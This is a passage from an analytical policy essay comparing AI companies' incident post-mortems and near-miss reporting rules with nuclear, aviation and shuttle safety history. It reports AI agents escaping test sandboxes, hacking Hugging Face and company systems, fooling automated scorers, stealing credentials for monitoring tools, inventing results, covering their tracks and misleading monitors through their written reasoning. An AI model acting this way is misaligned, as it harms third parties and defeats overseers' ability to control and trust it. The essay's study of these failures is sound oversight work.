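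Anthropic has also changed its explanation of what was to blame for a set of incidents. On July 30 it reported that Claude models had broken into outside systems during three hacking tests, which a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. It called the incidents closer to operational failures because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. It later concluded that the models had read the evidence in a biased way and had acted recklessly. The company regretted relying on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

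In its July 2026 account of its model for long tasks, OpenAI similarly disclosed failures that had come up in limited internal use, where no customer would have seen them.

### The accounts side by side

| Failure | What the company blamed | Earlier warning it admitted | Who found it first | What it changed | What outsiders cannot check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, February 2025 | One employee | None | Users | Removed the instruction | Why reviewers missed it |
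| Grok, May 2025 | An unauthorized change | None | Unclear, though the replies were public | Promised more checks, published prompts | Who made the change, and how |
| Grok, July 2025 | A code update | None | Unclear, though the posts were public | Removed old code, published the new prompt | Whether deliberate instructions contributed |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Combined training changes and its own decision to launch | Testers' unease | Testers in part, then users and staff | Let bad behavior block a launch | Who decided, and under what pressure |
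| Claude, August 2025 | Three infrastructure bugs | Complaints that looked like normal variation | Users | Promised more sensitive tests | How many bad answers went unreported |
| Claude Code, March 2026 | Three product changes | Complaints from early March | Users | Broader tests, more staff on the public version | How much customers' work suffered |
| Reasoning exposed in training, disclosed April 2026 | A technical error and insufficient rigor | A smaller error of the same kind | Anthropic | Promised faster progress on safeguards | The effect on the model's reasoning |
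| Biological filters off, disclosed August 2026 | An internal setting on an overlooked platform | None | Apparently Anthropic | Restored the filters, corrected its February rating | Misuse that its search missed |
| Break-ins during tests, disclosed July 2026 | A misconfiguration, and later the models too | Milder behavior in earlier models | Anthropic | New tests and monitoring, an outside investigation | Whether its search found every case |

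Only xAI blamed an individual. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly blamed systems and processes, so there is little support in this sample for Sagan's prediction that leaders will blame the person nearest the failure. Leaving out names can encourage people to report their mistakes, as on the aircraft carriers, but a company can also use it to avoid saying which manager took a risk and why. OpenAI's account of GPT-4o comes closest to explaining a decision.

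His view of learning fits these cases better, because similar faults recurred at xAI and Anthropic within months. The companies usually fixed the failed part quickly but were slower to fix the review or testing that should have caught the fault.

The table also separates failures that users had already seen from errors that Anthropic found in its own safety work. Companies could hardly deny what users had seen and could choose only how to explain it. Anthropic's disclosure of the errors it found is better evidence of openness, since it could probably have kept them secret.

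### How many failures go unpublished

The widest collection of such incidents comes from METR, the research group that helped investigate the Hugging Face intrusion. Its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave METR access to their most capable internal models. According to The Decoder, the report documented 44 incidents in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions, for example by breaking out of test environments, inventing results or covering their tracks. METR concluded that agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits when tasks were hard.

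According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the incidents came from public documents such as system cards, private reports by the companies, and cheating in METR's own tests. Under the terms quoted in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies had no editorial control, so they could not soften METR's conclusions. They could approve which non-public evidence appeared, which allowed them to keep an embarrassing case out of public view.

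METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists only two incidents that participating companies had shared anonymously. The companies may have had few unpublished incidents to share, or they may have shared only some of them. METR warns that it relied mostly on public reporting and cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or catch.

Published post-mortems don't show what share of its failures a company reports, because readers don't know how many occurred. Suppose one company has 12 incidents, detects 11 and publishes 10, while another has 1,000, detects 100 and publishes 10. Their public records look the same, although the first has published 83 percent of its failures and the second 1 percent. Trends can also mislead, since a company that cuts its incidents from 20 to 15 but raises the share it publishes from 50 to 80 percent will go from 10 published failures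 to 12 and seem to be getting worse.

Companies may not know how many incidents they have had. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for break-ins and found three incidents. It discovered a fourth, from January, only while preparing transcripts for METR. It then searched 481 million transcripts and found the same four and nothing else as serious. That is partly reassuring, because a search that missed half of all such incidents would have only about a 6 percent chance of finding all four again. But Anthropic already knew about these four when it designed the search, and it used Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts flagged in the first stage. In a separate test, one of its new monitors would have missed the worst of the four because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify the targets as simulated.

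Someone outside the company could estimate the reporting rate by drawing a random sample of its logs, counting the incidents, and checking how many the company had already published. If the sample contained 20 incidents and the company had published 5 of them, the rate would be about 25 percent, with a wide margin of error. METR's new agreement with Anthropic might allow something close to this. It runs for at least eight weeks, covers transcripts from beyond the period of the break-ins, and lets employees share confidential information. But its purpose is to investigate the four known incidents, and it covers only one company.

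The companies' defenders can argue that much of this candor goes beyond what the law requires. Zvi points out that Anthropic did not have to disclose much of what was in its August report. Redwood called the company's processes inadequate but praised it for reporting the training errors and urged it to continue. No outsider could have detected the exposed reasoning, and the account of the missing filters was certain to produce bad headlines.

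This is a strong argument against assuming that the companies hide whatever they can, but it does not show how complete their disclosures are. Anthropic's August report left out one incident entirely. The company had asked Claude Mythos 5 to check a draft against internal records. The model rated the omitted incident among the most informative about how well Anthropic's models are aligned, and suggested that the company could have published a less specific version. Anthropic called the model's criticisms fair and published them, so readers know that the incident exists but not what happened.

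The Next Web observes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Other developers may have no such gaps, may not have looked for them, or may have found some and not disclosed them. Until someone can distinguish these cases, a customer or regulator who ranks developers by their published failures will penalize the ones that look hardest and disclose the most.

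## Rules and proposals for reporting near-misses outside the company

Aviation had a similar problem fifty years ago, because a pilot who admitted mistakes looked worse in the records than one who kept quiet. The government arranged for pilots to report to an agency that could not punish them. Writers on AI policy often cite this program, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, as a model. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) calls it the "gold standard" for voluntary reporting to an agency that is not a regulator.

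### Why pilots report to NASA

The system grew out of the 1974 crash in Virginia. Six weeks earlier, according to NASA (2021), a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) opened a reporting program. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, says that the program received no reports for six months, and that the airline pilots' union told the FAA that the agency could not be the one to receive them. The FAA could suspend a pilot's license, so a pilot who confessed to it gave it evidence against himself. In April 1976 NASA, which has no such power, began collecting the reports. The FAA still helps to pay for the system.

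NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how the agency protects people who report. Two analysts screen each report within five working days, and an analyst may call the reporter with questions. NASA then removes the identifying details, sends back the part of the form that carries the reporter's name, and destroys the original. NBAA (2012), a business aviation group, quoted the system's director as saying that NASA had never broken anyone's confidentiality in a million reports.

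A federal rule quoted by NASA (2016) bars the FAA from using the reports for enforcement unless they concern an accident or a crime. The FAA can still record a violation it learns of in some other way, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend his license if the violation was inadvertent, he reported it within ten days, and he had no other violation in the previous five years.

NASA received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023, more than two million in total. By then it had issued 7,436 safety alerts, about one for every 278 reports. After a 2023 alert about confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport, an airport official replied that the area met the standards but staff would enlarge one marking and move it.

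NASA cannot order anyone to make such a change. It also cannot tell from the reports how common a hazard is, because people choose what to report. The number of reports fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, presumably because the pandemic grounded so many aircraft. SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* notes that each report gives one person's subjective view. Once NASA has removed the name, nobody can go back to the reporter to check it.

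Accidents go to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates a small number of serious events in depth. The board is not a regulator, but it can subpoena records and witnesses, and it publishes findings about named companies and the FAA. Wei and Heim write that companies are more willing to take part because it gives them access to information about the accident.

An AI version of NASA's system might have received a report of the messages OpenAI's agents exchanged in May 2026, before they had harmed anyone. The July attack on Hugging Face would have been a case for something like the board. A single body would probably do both jobs badly. Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems aim at both learning and accountability, because the threat of a fine discourages reports that people could learn from.

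### Whether a near-miss counts

California, New York and the European Union have instead required AI developers to report serious incidents to a government office. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The law recognizes four kinds of incident:

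- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

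Only the last kind requires no actual harm, so it is the only way a near-miss can qualify.

New York's RAISE Act, in the amended text of the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses the same four definitions but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident after they determine that it has occurred or know enough to reasonably believe it has. Reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the office may write rules requiring more information after an incident, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein.

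The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. It gives companies two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property or the environment. It is the only one of the three texts that defines a near-miss, as "a situation in which a serious incident could have, but ultimately did not, materialise."

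The code sets no deadlines for near-misses. A revealing near-miss can oblige a company to review its safety framework, and the EU's AI Office receives any updated version. The code's incident reports can also include data on near-misses, but a company files a report only after a serious incident.

The table applies these definitions to the July attack and to the three warnings before it. The dates for the two states show when a report would have been due if the event had met the state's definition and, for New York, if the law had already been in force.

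| Event in 2026 | California and New York definition | EU code | California deadline | New York deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 26: agents exchange messages and reach the internet | Probably not met | Near-miss, no report due | June 10 | May 29 |
| June 27: staff trace a security alert to agents in a hacking test | Probably not met | Near-miss, no report due | July 12 | June 30 |
| July 5: agents have administrator control of an internal service | Arguable | Near-miss, no report due | July 20 | July 8 |
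| July 11–13: attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI traced to its models on July 20 | Arguable, but California says not met | Probably met, report due July 25 | August 4 | July 23 |

Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's emergency office, told an August 10 hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* adds that similar escapes disclosed by Anthropic and Meta did not trigger the law either. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, says it is "far from clear" whether the law required a report.

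Snow is clearly right about the first three definitions, since nobody died and the damage was far below a billion dollars. The fourth is harder to judge. Most of the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer, which looks like deceiving their developer, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not to provoke an escape. But a company lawyer could reply that exploiting a software flaw is not deception, and that a break-in that hurt nobody does not show a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

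The rule's main weakness is that the company makes that last judgment itself, at least at first. On June 27 the staff on call thought the test could continue, so they would be unlikely to have told the state that the same alert pointed to a greater risk of catastrophe. A duty that depends on the company's judgment of an event's seriousness will miss the warnings that the company misjudges, as OpenAI did with all three.

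A better trigger would be something staff can observe directly, such as a model getting into a network or account that its operators had not given it access to. All three warnings would have met that test, and a report of the first would have been due in California a month before the attack. Officials there might not have understood the report, and OpenAI might have continued anyway. But someone at the company would have had to write down what the agents were doing and ask who else had seen it. On July 5 the leaders responsible for detection and response still did not know about the messages.

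In Europe the attack probably counted, because the code lists cyberattacks among serious breaches. But the AI Act's definition takes precedence over the code, and it requires that an incident lead to one of several listed harms, as draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) notes. A cyberattack alone is not a listed harm, and OpenAI could dispute whether an attack that Hugging Face contained did serious harm to property. Data on the earlier warnings could have waited for a follow-up report around August 22, four days before OpenAI published its own account.

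California might also learn of near-misses from another source. Large developers must send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The company decides what goes into the assessment, so this channel also depends on its judgment. Both these summaries and the incident reports are exempt from public records requests. From January 2027 the emergency office must publish a yearly report with anonymized totals of the incidents it has reviewed. If the attack on Hugging Face did not qualify, the first report may cover very few incidents.

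According to The Next Web, OpenAI now wants California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed.

### Employees who report

A rule's dependence on the company's judgment matters less if employees can safely bypass their managers. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain employees for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and share the disclosures with directors every quarter. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

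SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that it excludes outside evaluators and sets a high threshold for harm. An engineer who noticed the messages in May would have had little protection unless he had reasonable cause to see a danger on the scale of 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage, or unless some law had been violated.

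The law is designed to protect people who expose a danger their employer has created, whereas NASA also encourages people to report their own mistakes. The staff who let OpenAI's test continue on June 27 would have had to report themselves.

New York's final law leaves out whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The EU code lists the absence of retaliation as one sign of a healthy risk culture. The experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter thought existing legal protection too limited and urged the AI Office to open a dedicated channel for whistleblowers.

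### Outside auditors and investigators

New York also dropped a requirement for third-party audits, as did California. A July 2025 draft of California's SB 53 would have required the audits every year from 2030, according to the California State Assembly. After the attack, the lawmakers behind the California and New York laws and an Illinois colleague urged the companies to form a safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

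Under a White House accord of September 2026, six companies are to have internal safety teams and outside auditors by December 31. Auditors can examine near-misses only if the company records them. The Navy, for example, kept no record of the arresting-gear errors that carrier crews caught and corrected.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors read internal governance records, interview staff, examine how the company makes safety decisions, and return after a serious incident. These auditors could ask who approved the restart of OpenAI's tests on July 7, a question outside the terms of the August investigation. The first of the proposal's four levels of assurance matches the best current practice, and the second is a near-term goal for the leading companies. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the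 methods for the top two levels do not exist yet.

METR, which supplied two of the August investigators, wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones. As The Decoder describes the proposal, the researchers would run the models involved, try to reproduce the behavior, read complete transcripts and search the training data for similar cases. They might also remove parts of the training data to see whether the behavior changes. METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months, longer than the six days investigators spent on site in August.

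METR's questions are mainly about the models, such as whether they deceived people or colluded, and which training runs reinforced the behavior. Its researchers could interview staff, but the proposal puts less emphasis on why people ignored a warning. The transportation board normally investigates a company's management as well as its crew and equipment. An inquiry limited to why the model acted as it did could repeat the mistake of blaming the operator, with the model in the operator's place.

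### Objections to wider reporting

The most serious objection to reporting is legal exposure, because a company that reports a near-miss creates evidence against itself. SB 53 exempts reports from public records requests, but it does not stop the attorney general from using them or a plaintiff from seeking them in a lawsuit. The law does separate the office that receives reports from the official who enforces it, as in aviation, whereas the 2025 draft would have given both roles to the attorney general.

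Legislators could go further and bar the use of promptly reported near-misses in enforcement, while leaving companies liable for real harm. Aviation's rule against repeat violations would be worth copying. A large company has more opportunity than a pilot to use immunity as permission to break rules, and OpenAI had seen three warnings in six weeks by July 7.

Security is a good reason to withhold details but a weak reason not to report a near-miss at all. A report might describe an unfixed software flaw, like the ones OpenAI's agents exploited, but a company could report the event at once and send the technical details after the repair. Protecting the company's identity is harder. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but the EU code's drafters assumed that its strictest duties would cover only 5 to 15 companies, so readers could often guess which one an anonymous report described.

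Trade secrets are less of an obstacle, at least for confidential reports. Brundage and colleagues note that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and hired security testers.

A broad trigger could bring in a flood of trivial reports, but NASA's experience suggests that a fairly large number is manageable. Six developers each reporting 50 near-misses a week would file 15,600 a year, about 15 percent of what NASA received in 2023. Automated monitors could produce far more. For minor events, companies could send monthly totals instead of separate reports, which would at least show whether a fault was becoming more common.

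Auditors who depend on the companies they audit may be reluctant to criticize them. Brundage and colleagues suggest disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a nonprofit body to oversee the auditors. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. New York's law charges large developers a share of the cost of the office that oversees them, and a similar levy could pay for auditors whom the companies do not choose.

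## What the nuclear and AI cases share, where they differ, and what follows for self-assessment

The new reporting laws leave most judgments about an AI near-miss to the company that had it. The nuclear record can help us decide how far to trust those judgments, but only if AI developers fail in the same ways as the commands that ran the nuclear arsenal. The table compares the main cases.

| Case | Complexity | Coupling | Who noticed first | Operator blame | What the organization reported | Pressure to continue | Outside scrutiny | Did it recur? |
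|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile crisis, 1962 | High | Tight during the alert | Military staff | Little | Much detail in secret histories, with gaps | The crisis itself | Almost none for decades | Yes, test data in 1979 |
| Unsafe older bombs, 1961–1990 | High in a crash or fire | Tight in a crash | Sandia's engineers | Little | Briefings to officials | Readiness and cost | Congress and the press, late | The fault remained for years |
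| Thule crash, 1968 | High | Tight | Aircrew | No | The crash, but not the plane's mission | Airborne alert | Danish government | It followed a similar crash in 1966 |
| NORAD alarms, 1979–80 | High | Fairly tight | Duty officers | Yes, the "wrong tape" story | Candid to the president, reassuring in public | Warning could not stop | Senators and GAO | Yes, within months |
| Minot flight, 2007 | Low | Loose | Crew at Barksdale | In part | The flight and a wider decline | Other missions came first | Expert panels, Senate | Not the flight itself |
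| Missile-crew cheating, 2014 | Low | Loose | Investigators | In part | The cheating and its causes | Demand for perfect scores | Expert review | Unclear |
| Grok, 2025 | Low | Loose | Users, at least once | Yes | Short explanations | Unknown | Users and the press | Yes, within three months |
| GPT-4o's flattery, 2025 | High | Loose | Testers, in part | No | Its own wrong decision | Favorable test results | Users | Unclear |
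| Claude's lower quality, 2025–26 | High | Loose | Users | No | Three overlapping faults each time | Unknown | Users | Yes, after seven months |
| Claude's missing filters, 2026 | Low | Loose | Apparently Anthropic | No | The fault and a higher risk rating | Unknown | None known | It lasted eleven months |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026 | High | Loose for weeks, then tight | Staff saw signs, the victim found the attack | Partly, of the models | Dates and causes, few reasons for decisions | Release dates, according to two employees | Researchers, Congress, states | Yes, within days of a repair |

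Perrow's two properties, complexity and tight coupling, explain less of this than one might expect. Four of the eleven failures were simple, and none of the AI failures was tightly coupled at the stage when staff still had a good chance to prevent it. Simple faults also recurred. xAI, for example, let a second unapproved instruction reach the public within three months. Whether a fault recurred seems to have depended more on what people did after the first failure than on how complex the system was.

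The two fields differ most in who noticed the faults first. Insiders found nearly every nuclear fault because nobody else could see the equipment, whereas users found several of the AI faults, sometimes before the company found them in its own tests.

### Sagan's obstacles in both fields

Two of Sagan's four obstacles to learning, ambiguous feedback and secrecy, appear clearly in both fields. Pentagon officials treated bombs that had crashed without exploding as evidence of safety, and OpenAI's on-call staff traced an alert to a hacking test and let the test continue. Secrecy in AI comes from trade secrets and customers' privacy rather than classification.

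Blame appears in both fields but is weaker in AI, where only xAI singled out an employee. The remaining obstacle is people hiding or softening reports because they fear punishment. So far, only the nuclear record contains good evidence of this.

Evidence of a different problem at OpenAI emerged in September. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes a *New York Times* report that two employees had emailed top executives months before the attack, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said no new security measures followed.

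The employees are anonymous, but the newspaper saw the messages, and OpenAI has since acknowledged that it did not run its monitors of written reasoning on these hacking tests. If the report is right, the warning reached executives despite any fear of raising it, and they put the schedule first, much as Pentagon officials heard Sandia's briefings and left the old bombs in service.

### The normalization of deviance

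In her 1996 study of the space shuttle Challenger, the sociologist Diane Vaughan explained how capable people come to make such choices. Engineers had seen erosion in the rubber seals of the booster rockets on earlier flights, and each safe return made the erosion seem more acceptable. The night before the launch in January 1986, engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol warned that the cold could make the seals fail, but by then the people urging caution had to prove that the launch was unsafe.

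Vaughan used the term "normalization of deviance" for the process by which a practice that breaks a safety norm comes to seem normal because nothing bad happens. No one has to act in bad faith for this to occur. The managers who approved the Challenger launch sincerely believed it was safe.

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI companies are prone to the same drift. They identify four mechanisms behind it:

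- Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle and shifts the burden of proof onto whoever wants to wait.
- False assurance from prior success leads people to treat the absence of a disaster as evidence of safety.
- Structural secrecy keeps information from the people who need it, through the ordinary division of labor, even if nobody conceals anything.
- Independent oversight erodes as regulators come to work with an industry more than they check it.

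Oversight of the Boeing 737 MAX had eroded before two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019. Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the regulator's behalf, and managers at the regulator overruled concerns raised by the agency's engineers. AI developers have even more control over their supervision, because they write most of their safety policies, run the tests and decide whether the results permit a release.

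Barkett and colleagues admit that full evidence of this kind of drift exists only after a disaster. Safety researchers have left AI companies, and the companies have revised their policies, but both could also happen in organizations that are learning. The paper's three case studies all ended badly, so they can show how drift works but not how often it leads to disaster. The Berkeley group had the opposite selection problem because it studied organizations with good safety records.

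The paper proposes a way to tell drift from learning. A learning company would revise its safety policies in response to new safety evidence, while a drifting one would revise them in response to competitors, usually by loosening them. If rivals' releases and important safety findings each come about once a month, nearly every revision will follow both within a few weeks, so researchers would have to rely mainly on whether the rules became stricter or looser.

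Normalization of deviance fits Minot, where crews took small shortcuts for years, and the Pentagon's confidence in its older bombs. It fits the events at OpenAI that summer less well. The shuttle engineers saw O-ring erosion on flight after flight, whereas the warnings at OpenAI were scattered among different groups, which is closer to structural secrecy.

### Where the comparison is weak

An AI company cannot order its researchers to stay. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, a study of what AI developers could learn from past disasters, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) point out that leading experts can choose among employers and do move when they think a firm is not serious about safety. Several have spoken publicly after leaving. Barkett and colleagues name three who left OpenAI: Daniel Kokotajlo, Jan Leike and William Saunders.

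Some companies also make it easier to speak up without leaving. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) credits Anthropic with having an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of its safety policy. Of the companies it rated, only Anthropic had promised not to use non-disparagement agreements in ways that could stop people from publicly raising safety concerns.

A researcher who resigns from an AI company can warn the public but no longer has a say in the company's next test. Peurifoy, by contrast, stayed at Sandia, where he could refuse to approve a new weapon without the safer design.

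Developers can also repair their systems much faster than an air force can. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* records that on July 20, the day the company linked its models to the attack, it completely blocked the hacking test from running. Five days later it stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible. The Air Force took 16 years to take the W69-armed missile off its alert bombers. However, developers can restart software just as easily as they stop it, as OpenAI did when it resumed testing on July 7.

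AI tests also produce far more failures to study, because developers can run a test thousands of times, while Sandia's engineers could not crash thousands of loaded bombers. Runs without failures are informative too. If 3,000 runs of a test produce no escape, a developer can be about 95 percent confident that the escape rate in that test is below 1 in 1,000.

That confidence applies only to conditions like those in the test. *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies*, a forum essay, points out that carriers, hospitals and power plants repeat roughly the same task and usually learn of mistakes quickly. It suggests that designing new aircraft may be a closer parallel to AI research than flying them from a carrier. An AI developer gets plenty of feedback about models that cheat on tests, but almost none about the rare failure that would do the most harm.

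### Where the comparison is stronger than it looks

The Strategic Air Command competed with rivals for its budget, but it had no customers to lose. With every release, AI companies risk losing customers to a competitor that skips a safety check, and their governments also treat AI as a matter of national rivalry.

The companies are also young. Barkett and colleagues note that none of the leading developers is much more than a decade old, whereas Boeing had five decades of experience with the 737. The Navy's carriers also operated for decades, and lost many aircraft, before they reached the standard the Berkeley group admired.

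An AI model is harder to test than a bomb. A bomb burns in a test fire much as it would in a crash, but an AI model may behave differently when it detects signs of a test. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay by a former ExxonMobil engineer, explains the danger by distinguishing evident failures from hidden ones. A flat tire on a moving car is an evident failure, while a flat spare is hidden because the driver may not discover it until he needs the tire.

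A developer who trains a model until it passes every test for deception may have made it honest, or may have made it better at beating the tests, which turns a visible failure into a hidden one. Each new model can also behave differently from the last, so a good record with one is only weak evidence about the next.

The AI industry's main advantage over the military is that outsiders use its products and complain, but it loses this advantage when models stay inside the company. Jackson and Ford (2026) report in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that 95 percent of the agents in the period the investigators examined ran on a model that OpenAI had not released. Only a small number of OpenAI's staff used that model, so no customer could have noticed how it tended to behave, and the outside investigators did not get access to it either. Outsiders learned of the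 model only because it had broken into another company's servers, and they might never have heard of it if it had stayed on OpenAI's own network.

The nuclear comparison is therefore fairly loose for a public chatbot. For an internal model it is close, apart from the speed of repair.

### Can a developer be reliable with a product it does not understand?

Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, was early to argue that where mistakes could be catastrophic, the people and the AI together must work as a high-reliability organization. Anyone should be able to halt operations. News of a near-miss should spread through the whole organization instead of following a fixed reporting path, so that it might reach someone with the right expertise. This practice could have helped OpenAI in May 2026.

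Kroll and colleagues find a precedent in the software industry. Large internet companies use a discipline called site reliability engineering to keep complicated, constantly changing services running. Its main tool is the error budget, a limit on failure that managers accept in advance. A service that promises to be available 99.9 percent of the time can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If it exceeds that, engineers can delay new launches. Managers can usually override the delay, but they then have to account for that decision in a post-mortem.

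If OpenAI had set an error budget of one unexplained breach of its test environment, the tests would have stopped by June 27. But error budgets are meant for failures that a company can tolerate occasionally, and they work partly because downtime costs the company money. Safety engineers try to prevent certain losses altogether, including losses to other people.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, doubts that anyone knows how to apply high-reliability engineering to more advanced AI. From 2015 to 2021 he worked at an engineering firm where colleagues built devices such as guidance systems for submarine-launched nuclear missiles. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, he explains that they knew exactly what each device had to do and in what conditions. They had models that predicted its performance from the properties of its parts, and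 they compared those predictions with detailed measurements from tests. A mismatch could reveal a problem nobody had thought of.

Byrnes argues that nobody can write such a specification for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. His example is an AI that founds and runs a company. When Jeff Bezos started Amazon in 1994, nobody could have told him exactly how to run a cloud computing business, because no such business existed yet. Byrnes still calls the engineering the bare minimum for getting something right the first time in new conditions, and he thinks the field is nowhere near able to do it.

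Byrnes was replying to Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had called the rejection of other fields' safety practices a dumb mistake and wanted hundreds of pages specifying how AI should behave. Byrnes rejects the idea that developers need to specify only what an AI must not do, arguing that a capable AI would find loopholes in any list of prohibitions. He adds that if the AI could follow the spirit of the rules, a single line would work as well as 300 pages.

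Copies of one AI model are likely to share its faults, and at OpenAI about 1,200 agents used a forbidden message board together. A data center full of AIs may therefore provide less redundancy than a commenter on the essay suggests, who reasons that the reliable AIs could make up for the others.

A better reply, which another commenter takes from Leveson's methods, is that engineers do not have to specify everything a system does if they can specify the states it must never enter. For example, OpenAI did not need a theory of its models' motives to decide that no agent in a hacking test should be able to reach the internet.

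Byrnes is probably right about the models themselves. La Porte and Consolini also wrote that high-reliability organizations have nearly full technical knowledge of their operations, which no AI developer has. But much of what failed at OpenAI in June and July was ordinary management, such as who heard about an alert and who could restart a test. High-reliability practices can improve that now. They may help less as models get better at breaking through barriers, since OpenAI's agents had already found software flaws that nobody knew about.

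### What each theory advises

Under high-reliability theory, AI developers should build reporting channels, give people authority to stop work, and train for failure. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends easy ways to report near-misses, protection for people who pass concerns upward, and a routine for changing tests and policies in response to reports. OpenAI needed the routine most, because its staff had seen the messages in May but had not stopped them.

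Kroll and colleagues add that allowing people to object achieves little unless the organization has agreed beforehand to treat certain objections as decisive. For training, they recommend the premortem, in which a team imagines that its project has already failed and works out why.

Normal accident theory's advice is to simplify, slow down or forgo the work. OpenAI simplified after the attack. It removed the shared service from that research environment, gave test workloads stronger isolation, and at first blocked all their outgoing connections. Removing the service was a better repair than the July 5 patch because agents there can no longer exploit it.

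Adding controls is less certain to help, because attackers can target the controls too. When agents broke into OpenAI's own systems on July 19, they read 956 stored secrets. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that these included credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. Kroll and colleagues, following Leveson, argue that a new control can reduce risk if engineers derive it from an explicit model of the whole system, but that removing the hazard is better.

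Both schools can support a decision not to use AI for a particular purpose. The MIRI essay holds that mature industries do not begin an operation unless they can guarantee the required level of safety. Dietterich, drawing on high-reliability theory, reached a similar conclusion. He cites police in South Wales, whose face recognition system caught 234 wanted people at 15 public events but raised 2,451 false alarms. He thought officers could manage the false alarms when they had time to check each one, but not when facing a possibly armed suspect, so he concluded that police should not put the system in body cameras. Ruling out unsafe uses is harder for a general-purpose model, because its developer does not know everything people will use it for.

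### When to believe a self-assessment

Normal accident theory also gives reason to distrust an organization's assessment of its own safety. Outsiders still have to give that assessment some weight, because they often have little else to go on. The most informative signs are those that a careful company shows much more often than a careless one.

Suppose a careful company has a 60 percent chance of disclosing a fault that it fixed before any outsider knew, and a careless one has a 10 percent chance. Someone who initially thinks the two kinds are equally likely should be about 86 percent sure that the company is careful after one such disclosure. Admitting a fault that users have already seen is much weaker evidence. If a careful company has a 95 percent chance of admitting it and a careless one has a 90 percent chance, the admission raises confidence only from 50 to 51 percent.

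The table applies this and five other signs to OpenAI's handling of the Hugging Face incident.

| Sign | OpenAI's record |
|---|---|
| It fixed faults before outsiders learned of them, then disclosed them | Partly. It disclosed the attack on its own systems, but Hugging Face found the other attack first |
| It published findings that reflect badly on it | Yes. It found that its training had sometimes rewarded the behavior |
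| It explained decisions as well as technical causes | No. Its report does not explain why tests continued on June 27 or resumed on July 7 |
| Staff concerns changed something before anyone outside came to harm | Barely. One alert led to a patch and a two-day pause, and two employees say executives ignored their warnings |
| It gave up something valuable | Yes, but only after the attack |
| Outsiders could check its account | Partly. Three researchers had six days and limited access |

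OpenAI made real sacrifices. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that it was delaying the release of its next model, Astra, while it reconsidered its safety practices. On this record, readers have fairly good reason to believe what OpenAI wrote about its agents, but much less reason to assume that the company has explained why its staff and executives did not act sooner.

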